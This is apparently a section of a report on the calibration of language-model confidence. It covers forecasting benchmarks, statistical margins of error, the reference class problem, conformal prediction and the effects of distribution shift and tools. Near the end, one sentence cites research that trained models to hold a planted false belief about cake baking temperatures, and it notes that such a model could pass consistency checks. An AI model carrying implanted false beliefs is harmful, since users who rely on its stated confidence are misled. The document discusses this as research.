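In the spring tournament, Metaculus's own bots typically searched for recent news rather than answering from memory, forecast each question five times and combined the results. Metaculus instructed them to consider how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each outcome might come about. It also told them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, which is useful when about two thirds of the yes-or-no questions turn out "no". Outside developers could also combine several models and search services. Such a system's forecast may be well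 supported, but it is not what a single model would state if a user simply asked.

Metaculus' *FutureEval* also ranks major models that all use one fixed prompt, which comes closer to testing the models themselves. In spring, Metaculus ran eight models in a standard version and with more reasoning, and all eight scored higher with more reasoning. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind specialised forecasting systems in November 2026.

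A second benchmark, ForecastBench, gave similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation.

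*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a more basic objection about the questions that ForecastBench takes from prediction markets. The systems received the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by 11 August, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, so a system that just repeated the price would have done better than most of them. None beat the price once Dominus allowed for the large number of comparisons.

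If a market price of 85% is well calibrated, a model that repeats it still gives its user a good forecast, with a source the user can check. But the test result then supports confidence in the market rather than in the model's own ability to judge evidence. It wouldn't justify the model's confidence on a question that has no market, such as whether it has remembered a film's director correctly.

Forecasting scores also combine calibration with knowledge of the events. Two systems could get the same score if one was better informed and the other was better calibrated, as Gemini and Claude did on ConfidenceBench. The tournament results show that AI systems can produce very good probabilities when they have current information and a careful procedure, but they don't show how often events happen when those systems give them an 85% chance.

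### The newest models

Neither Michael and colleagues nor ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026. Some newer entries on Humanity's Last Exam also lack a calibration error. Scale Labs lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 with an accuracy of 46.1% but no calibration figure, and Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* gives Claude Fable 5 an accuracy of 55.5% on the text-only questions without reporting calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine model families and found that developers' own reports rarely include calibration figures.

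Results from earlier generations give some reason to expect newer models to improve. On ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus's Brier score improved from 0.191 in version 4.1 to 0.149 in version 4.5 and 0.103 in version 4.6. But its expected calibration error rose from 0.124 to 0.141 before falling to 0.069, so the first improvement in Brier score came from more correct answers and better discrimination, not from better calibration. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse on every measure than the older Gemini 2.5 models. Users therefore can't safely assume that a new model is better calibrated than the last one.

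## Does a good test record justify confidence in the next answer?

Suppose a user does have a test record for the model they are using. The model now states 90% confidence that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the user reasons as follows:

1. In the test, 90% of the answers the model gave with 90% confidence were right.
2. This question is like the questions in the test.
3. So 90% is a reasonable confidence in this answer.

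People reason this way about doctors and thermometers. The next answer could be wrong however good the record is, so the argument isn't a logical proof. But the conclusion seems reasonable if both premises are true and the user knows nothing else relevant, though both premises are harder to establish than they look.

### How much 100 answers can show

If the test included 100 answers with 90% confidence and 90 were right, another 100 questions of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different result. The usual estimate of this uncertainty, for a share p of n answers, is:

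margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 90 correct answers out of 100, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or about six percentage points. The record therefore fits a long-run success rate from about 84% to 96%. It is strong evidence against a rate of 60%, but it can't distinguish 85% from 90%. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers, and reducing it to two points would take nearly 900.

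A test usually contains fewer answers at any one confidence level than its size suggests. ConfidenceBench has 200 questions, so a model that spread its answers evenly over ten confidence levels would have 20 at each, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Asking each question three times doesn't help much, because it adds no new questions. The margin of error also assumes that the answers are independent, but a model that confuses two directors may get every question about either of them wrong. If a user compares twenty models and picks the one with the best record, part of its lead is probably luck.

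Test records also go out of date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle that Matthew Frise raised for reliabilism in 2018. Weather forecasts are better now than twenty years ago, so how reliable it is to trust them depends on which years we count. A developer may replace the model behind an assistant without changing the assistant's name. Even if the model stays the same, some of its answers will become false. For example, "Malabo" will be the wrong answer to a question about the capital of Equatorial Guinea once the government has moved.

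### Two groups behind one number

Suppose a model answers 1,000 film questions and states 80% confidence each time. It gets 95% right on the 500 questions about famous films and 65% right on the 500 about obscure ones. Overall it gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated on the test as a whole, but its confidence is 15 points too low for famous films and 15 points too high for obscure ones.

Someone who asks about *Fight Club* should be about 95% confident in the answer, even though the model's stated confidence is 80% and its calibration error is zero. Stating 95% for famous films and 65% for obscure ones would improve the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1375. The model's 80% overall accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. If a user asked about nine obscure films for every famous one, the model would be right only 68% of the time.

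Dividing the questions further doesn't always help, because groups overlap. *Fight Club* is both a famous film and an adaptation of a novel. If the model were right about 95% of famous films and 75% of adaptations, and the test included no famous adaptations, the record would support both 95% and 75% confidence in an answer about *Fight Club*. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class. An event belongs to many classes, and the frequency may differ from one to another.

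Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a case about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people there, only ten paid. Ten of the 1,000 are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if we count him as a member of the audience, 10% if we count him as a Scout and 33% if we count him as a Canadian. (Taken literally, the numbers prove that Alfred paid, because nine Scouts and two Canadians make only ten people if one person is both. With twenty payers the problem returns.)

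In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of this difficulty affect other interpretations of probability besides the frequency one, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that it is really a problem. That is easier to accept if there is no single true probability that Fincher directed the film. Then 95% and 75% can both be good summaries of different information, though the user still has to decide which number to act on.

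Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, shows that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated in every group, because we can always collect a model's mistakes and call them a group. Hu discusses the fairness of risk scores, such as those used in criminal justice, and argues against the idea that a score means the same thing for everyone if it is calibrated within, say, each race. Each person also belongs to many other groups, and calibration within one of them doesn't establish what the score means for that person.

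It is more reasonable to ask for calibration in groups that people can recognise beforehand, for instance by subject, language or the fame of the film, than in a group made up of mistakes, which people can't identify until they know which answers are wrong. Computer scientists have developed this idea as multicalibration, which requires a model's probabilities to match the outcomes in each of many overlapping groups.

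Two models can pass the same multicalibration test and still disagree, but if they disagree often, those disagreements can be used to correct them. If one gives 90% and the other 60% on the same 500 questions, marking the answers will show that at least one model is wrong about that group of questions, and its forecasts for the group can be corrected. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) prove in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that repeating this correction soon makes the two models agree on almost every case.

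The result guarantees agreement but doesn't guarantee truth. In one example, a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain looks exactly like one where God chose the rainy days at random before time began. Agreement on 99% of cases also doesn't guarantee agreement on the remaining 1%. A company that asks a model 10,000 questions can accept these limits, because it mainly needs to know how many answers of each kind will be wrong. A good test record is weaker support for someone who will act on the answer to a single question.

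### What makes two questions alike

Reliabilists have a similar difficulty, called the generality problem. They judge a belief by the reliability of the process that produced it, but every process fits many descriptions. In an example by Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, Smith looks out a window on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree outside. The process could be described as perception, vision, or seeing a maple tree in sunlight, and each of these has its own success rate.

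One response is to count only features that affect how the mind processes information. The description of Smith's process would then include the lighting but not the colour of his socks. This approach suits language models fairly well, since experimenters can change one feature at a time and observe the effect. But Kim and Kang found that the text before an answer can greatly change its token probability, so a feature that seems irrelevant may still affect a model's processing.

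Another response is to use the broadest class that can't be divided into parts with different success rates. Critics reply that either several classes still qualify, or the dividing continues until each class contains only true beliefs or only false ones, which brings back Hu's group of mistakes. Erik Olsson instead relies on common sense, because people tend to agree on descriptions of middling generality, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". But people developed those habits by describing one another, and a model's strengths may not fit the same categories.

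Goldman's own reply is more helpful to users. Henry watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots with roughly the same technique. He can reasonably call her technique reliable without being able to describe it in detail. Similarly, a user can rely on a model's record with film questions without knowing how it answers them. But Henry has learned little about how Geraldine would shoot from twice the distance, and it is harder to tell when a question to a language model differs that much from the ones in its record.

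*Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) discusses an image classifier that labelled a photograph of a panda a gibbon, with 99% confidence, after someone had made changes to the picture that people could hardly see. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) mentions a related failure in a model that seems to recognise cows but has learned that grass predicts a cow. The model fails on cows away from their usual surroundings, though they look like ordinary cows to us.

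Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine an oncologist who has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases and an AI system that has been right in 990, and suppose that the two disagree about a patient. They argue that the AI's better record isn't enough to make its verdict better justified, because the kind of error matters as well as the number. This seems too strong for a typical patient, since the AI's ten failures already include its bizarre errors. The argument is more convincing for unusual patients, because doctors have some idea of what confuses other doctors but may not notice that a patient resembles the AI's ten failures.

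### A guarantee about averages

Conformal prediction, a technique from statistics, offers a stronger guarantee than an ordinary test record. It produces a set of possible answers that has a known chance of containing the right one. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the method, which we can apply to a model that guesses the year a film came out:

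1. Choose 99 films that nobody used to train the model, and note how many years off each guess is.
2. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th error, which might be four years.
4. For a new film, report the model's guess plus or minus four years.

The reported range has at least a 90% chance of containing the right year. If nothing distinguishes the new film from the 99 test films, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The range contains the right year if that error is among the 90 smallest. In general, for n test cases and a permitted error rate α, the method uses the error in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

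None of this requires the model to be good or its stated confidence to be calibrated. A poor model gets wider ranges. For a question about who directed a film, the method can return a list of names, such as "Fincher" alone or "Fincher or Coppola".

The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. Drawing 100 films at random and setting one aside satisfies this condition. The condition fails when a user asks about a film because they couldn't find its date anywhere, since such films are probably harder than the ones in the test.

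Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over cases and may not hold for a particular group. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), Barber, Candès and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions come with a 95% guarantee but are never right for patients under 25. If those patients make up 5% of the total and the predictions are right for everyone else, the guarantee still holds.

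A useful guarantee for each individual case is impossible without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues review earlier proofs that, when cases vary continuously, a method with a 95% guarantee for every case would have to give infinitely wide ranges. They then tried a weaker requirement, 95% for every group that contains at least a tenth of the patients. Any method that meets it does little better than raising the overall guarantee to 99.5%, which makes the ranges very wide. Statisticians can guarantee a rate within a few groups they choose in advance, but they need enough test cases in each.

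### When the subject changes

Several experiments in 2026 measured the effect of asking new questions that differ from the old ones. The effect depends partly on whether the new questions are easier or harder.

When questions become easier than those a rule was based on, the rule can be too cautious. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes systems that keep their error rate below a chosen level by answering only when their confidence passes a threshold. With a threshold set on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, Qwen and Gemma models answered none of the school science questions in the ARC Challenge, so they made no errors but were useless on that test. Adapting the threshold required marked examples from the new test.

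On harder questions, confidence may stop separating right answers from wrong ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance, after a switch to much harder biomedical questions. This is worse than ordinary overconfidence, which a user can adjust for after checking some answers in the new subject and finding, for example, that the model is right 70% of the time when it says 90%. No adjustment can make the number informative if answers given at 90% and at 50% are equally likely to be right.

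Methods that improve calibration keep some of their benefit in new subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state confidence on mathematics problems. They were better calibrated than models with simpler confidence training on science and trivia questions as well as mathematics, though clear gaps remained. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) corrected confidence using mathematics problems in some languages and tested the correction in others, where calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. A variant that did well on familiar questions did worse than the raw probabilities on different mathematics problems, so success on one set of questions doesn't reliably predict which method will transfer. Damani and colleagues' model was also much less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

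A user can therefore expect a test record to carry over in part to other subjects. If a model is well calibrated on history questions, its stated confidence on geography questions is probably more reliable than that of a model badly calibrated on both, but the geography answers it gives with 90% confidence may not be right 90% of the time.

### Leaked questions and wrong keys

A test question can also differ from the user's because the model has seen it before. If half of 100 test questions had appeared in the training text with their answers, the model might get all 50 of those right and 40 of the other 50. It would then score 90% on the test but only 80% on new questions. If it stated 90% confidence in every answer, its confidence would match its accuracy over the whole test, so the record wouldn't show that it was overconfident on new questions.

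Developers can search the training text for copies of test questions, but translations and paraphrases are harder to find. Private questions, like those in ConfidenceBench, and questions about future events are better protection. But remembering answers makes the test record misleading only when the model remembers something about the test that it won't have for the user's question. A model that knows who directed *Fight Club* because thousands of pages mention it can answer the user's question the same way it answered the test question.

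The test's answer key can also contain mistakes. Suppose the key marks 90 of a model's 100 answers as right but is wrong about five questions. If the model answered those five correctly, the key marked them wrong, and the model was right 95 times. If it made the same mistakes as the key, it was right only 85 times. Shared mistakes are likely when the model and the key's author learned from the same books. A user who asks why the key deserves trust faces the regress of justification again. Checking the key against the model's own answers is bootstrapping, like Roxanne checking her petrol gauge against its own readings.

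### What settles the answer

The regress is less troubling when something other than more text can show that an answer is wrong. How far that is possible depends on the question.

| What settles the answer | Example | Independence from training text | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation or a machine-checked proof | Is 2,021 a prime number? | Almost complete | Someone may have stated the problem wrongly |
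| Running a program | Does this code sort a list? | High | The trial runs may miss the cases where it fails |
| A recorded outcome | Did it rain in Madrid yesterday? | High, if the event came after training | Records contain mistakes, and some outcomes take years |
| Expert agreement | What does this scan show? | Partial | The experts and the model may have learned from the same sources |
| Nothing available | Should this firm hire a designer or a salesperson first? | None | Nobody can mark the answer |

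A proof checker can reject an invalid proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Recorded outcomes depend on people or instruments, but a weather station's rain measurements don't depend on what the model predicted. The credits of *Fight Club* are also a record. Although they are testimony, they come from the people who made the film and don't depend on the reviews.

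Expert agreement is harder to assess because some specialists have evidence from treating thousands of patients that isn't in any text, while others answer from a textbook and may only repeat what the model has read. Following patients over time would provide recorded outcomes for some of these questions.

Models have the longest test records on questions that are easy to mark, and users could often check those answers themselves. A user who can run a program the model wrote doesn't need to know that the model was 90% confident in it. A reliable confidence level would be more useful to someone deciding whom to hire, but no test record supports one for that decision, and a model's success at arithmetic is poor evidence that it has good judgment about hiring.

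Models that can use tools can do some of these checks themselves, but the effect on their confidence depends on the tool. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning with the tool, then compared its confidence on questions it got wrong in all three cases. On one set of trivia questions, average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88% without tools to 95% after training with search. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, it fell from 97% without tools to 87% after training with a program that runs code.

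Xuan and colleagues suggest that search results are noisy and make a model too sure, while code gives definite feedback. This is plausible because a search can nearly always find a page that seems to support an answer, and that page may repeat an error from the training text. But they tested search only on trivia and code only on mathematics, so the subject matter may explain part of the difference. Confidence of 87% in wrong answers is still far too high. Running code can confirm a calculation without showing that it was the right calculation for the problem.

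Search raised the model's accuracy on the trivia questions from 15.5% to 43.1%. After a search, a user may have good reason to trust the model's answers more but its stated confidence less. A record from tests without tools won't apply to the same model when it uses them.

### When there is no answer key

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose assessing advice that nobody can mark as right or wrong by testing how far the question can change before the model changes its recommendation. They use "warrant" to mean how widely a recommendation is supported, not whether it is correct. The table applies their four levels of test to the question of whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students.

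| Level | What changes | Example | Category if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Ask again ten times | No warrant |
| 1 | Only the presentation | Reverse the options, or ask which is worse | No warrant |
| 2 | The question becomes narrower | Ask about engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| 3 | The question becomes broader or moves to a related case | Ask about high-school students | Basic warrant |

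A recommendation that stays the same at all four levels is strongly warranted. A change at level 2 or 3 isn't necessarily a fault, because a laptop may be better for engineers and a tablet for art students. Users benefit from learning that the advice depends on who will use the device.

Vardi and Sedoc tried the method on 100 questions with seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations received strong warrant on 36 questions and no warrant on 25. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's recommendations received no warrant on 81. Vardi and Sedoc had no answer key, so they looked for indirect signs that the categories were meaningful.

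They first had 18 people judge whether 24 of the altered questions were narrower, broader or equivalent, and the majority chose the intended level for 23. They also used 40 questions that experts had sorted into the four categories or whose categories experts had checked. Average warrant rose in the expected order across the categories for five of six models, but even the best model matched the exact category only 60% of the time. Finally, they asked 63 people to answer the original 100 questions. People agreed with one another more on questions where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the seven models. The level 3 test added little to this relationship, perhaps because few recommendations reached it.

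Warrant often differed from stated confidence. One question asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets at a 100-seat venue or 750 tickets at a 1,000-seat one. Two models stated 100% confidence in their recommendations but changed them when asked again or when the wording changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45% confident about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, yet its answer passed every test. Adding warrant to stated confidence improved predictions of how far people would agree, and the improvement was significant for five of the models.

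Agreement among people is an imperfect guide to truth, though. They were almost evenly split on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, a question that measurements could help to answer, while two Claude models' answers got strong warrant. The tests also can't detect a mistake that a model makes consistently. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a stubborn model could get strong warrant for everything. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F might well have passed all four levels. The method is therefore better at exposing weak support, such as when a recommendation changes because the options swap places, than at confirming strong support.

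### What a user can infer that the model can't

When marked answers exist, the user can use them to improve on the model's stated confidence. Suppose a model gave 400 answers with 85% confidence and got 340 right, or 85%. Forty of the questions were about the directors of famous films, and it got 38 of those right, or 95%. Those 40 questions are more like the *Fight Club* question, but the margin of error for their accuracy is about seven percentage points, twice that for all 400.

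A reasonable compromise is to combine the two. If the user gives the overall rate the same weight as 40 extra answers, the estimate becomes (38 + 34) / 80, or 90%. The more success rates usually differ between groups, the more the user should rely on the small group rather than the whole record. Whatever the weight, 60% would be much too low.

The user may also know why they are asking. People often turn to a model after an ordinary search has failed, so their questions may be harder than those in a test. The user may also know that two other models disagreed about the answer, or that the facts changed last month. Each of these is a reason for the user's confidence to differ from the model's test accuracy, even though the model still states 85% confidence.

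The model normally has none of this information. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model has learned how people express confidence and that its calibration has to come from outside, for example from adjustments based on marked answers. The paper underestimates training that rewards accurate confidence, which can build some of the correction into the weights. Even a model trained this way can't tell a user how many of the answers it gave with 85% confidence were right, unless someone gives it the figures.

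Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that on reliabilist views, an AI system's outputs can be justified if they reliably track the truth, even if the system has no understanding of truth. The success rate a user measures could then justify the model's own confidence, even though only the user knows that rate.

Developers could put the model's test record into the prompt so that the model could cite it. The model would then be relying on testimony about itself and, like the user, would have to judge whether the new question is similar to the old ones. It might judge this better than the user if it could recognise which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Researchers could test this by comparing the confidence it states with and without the record.
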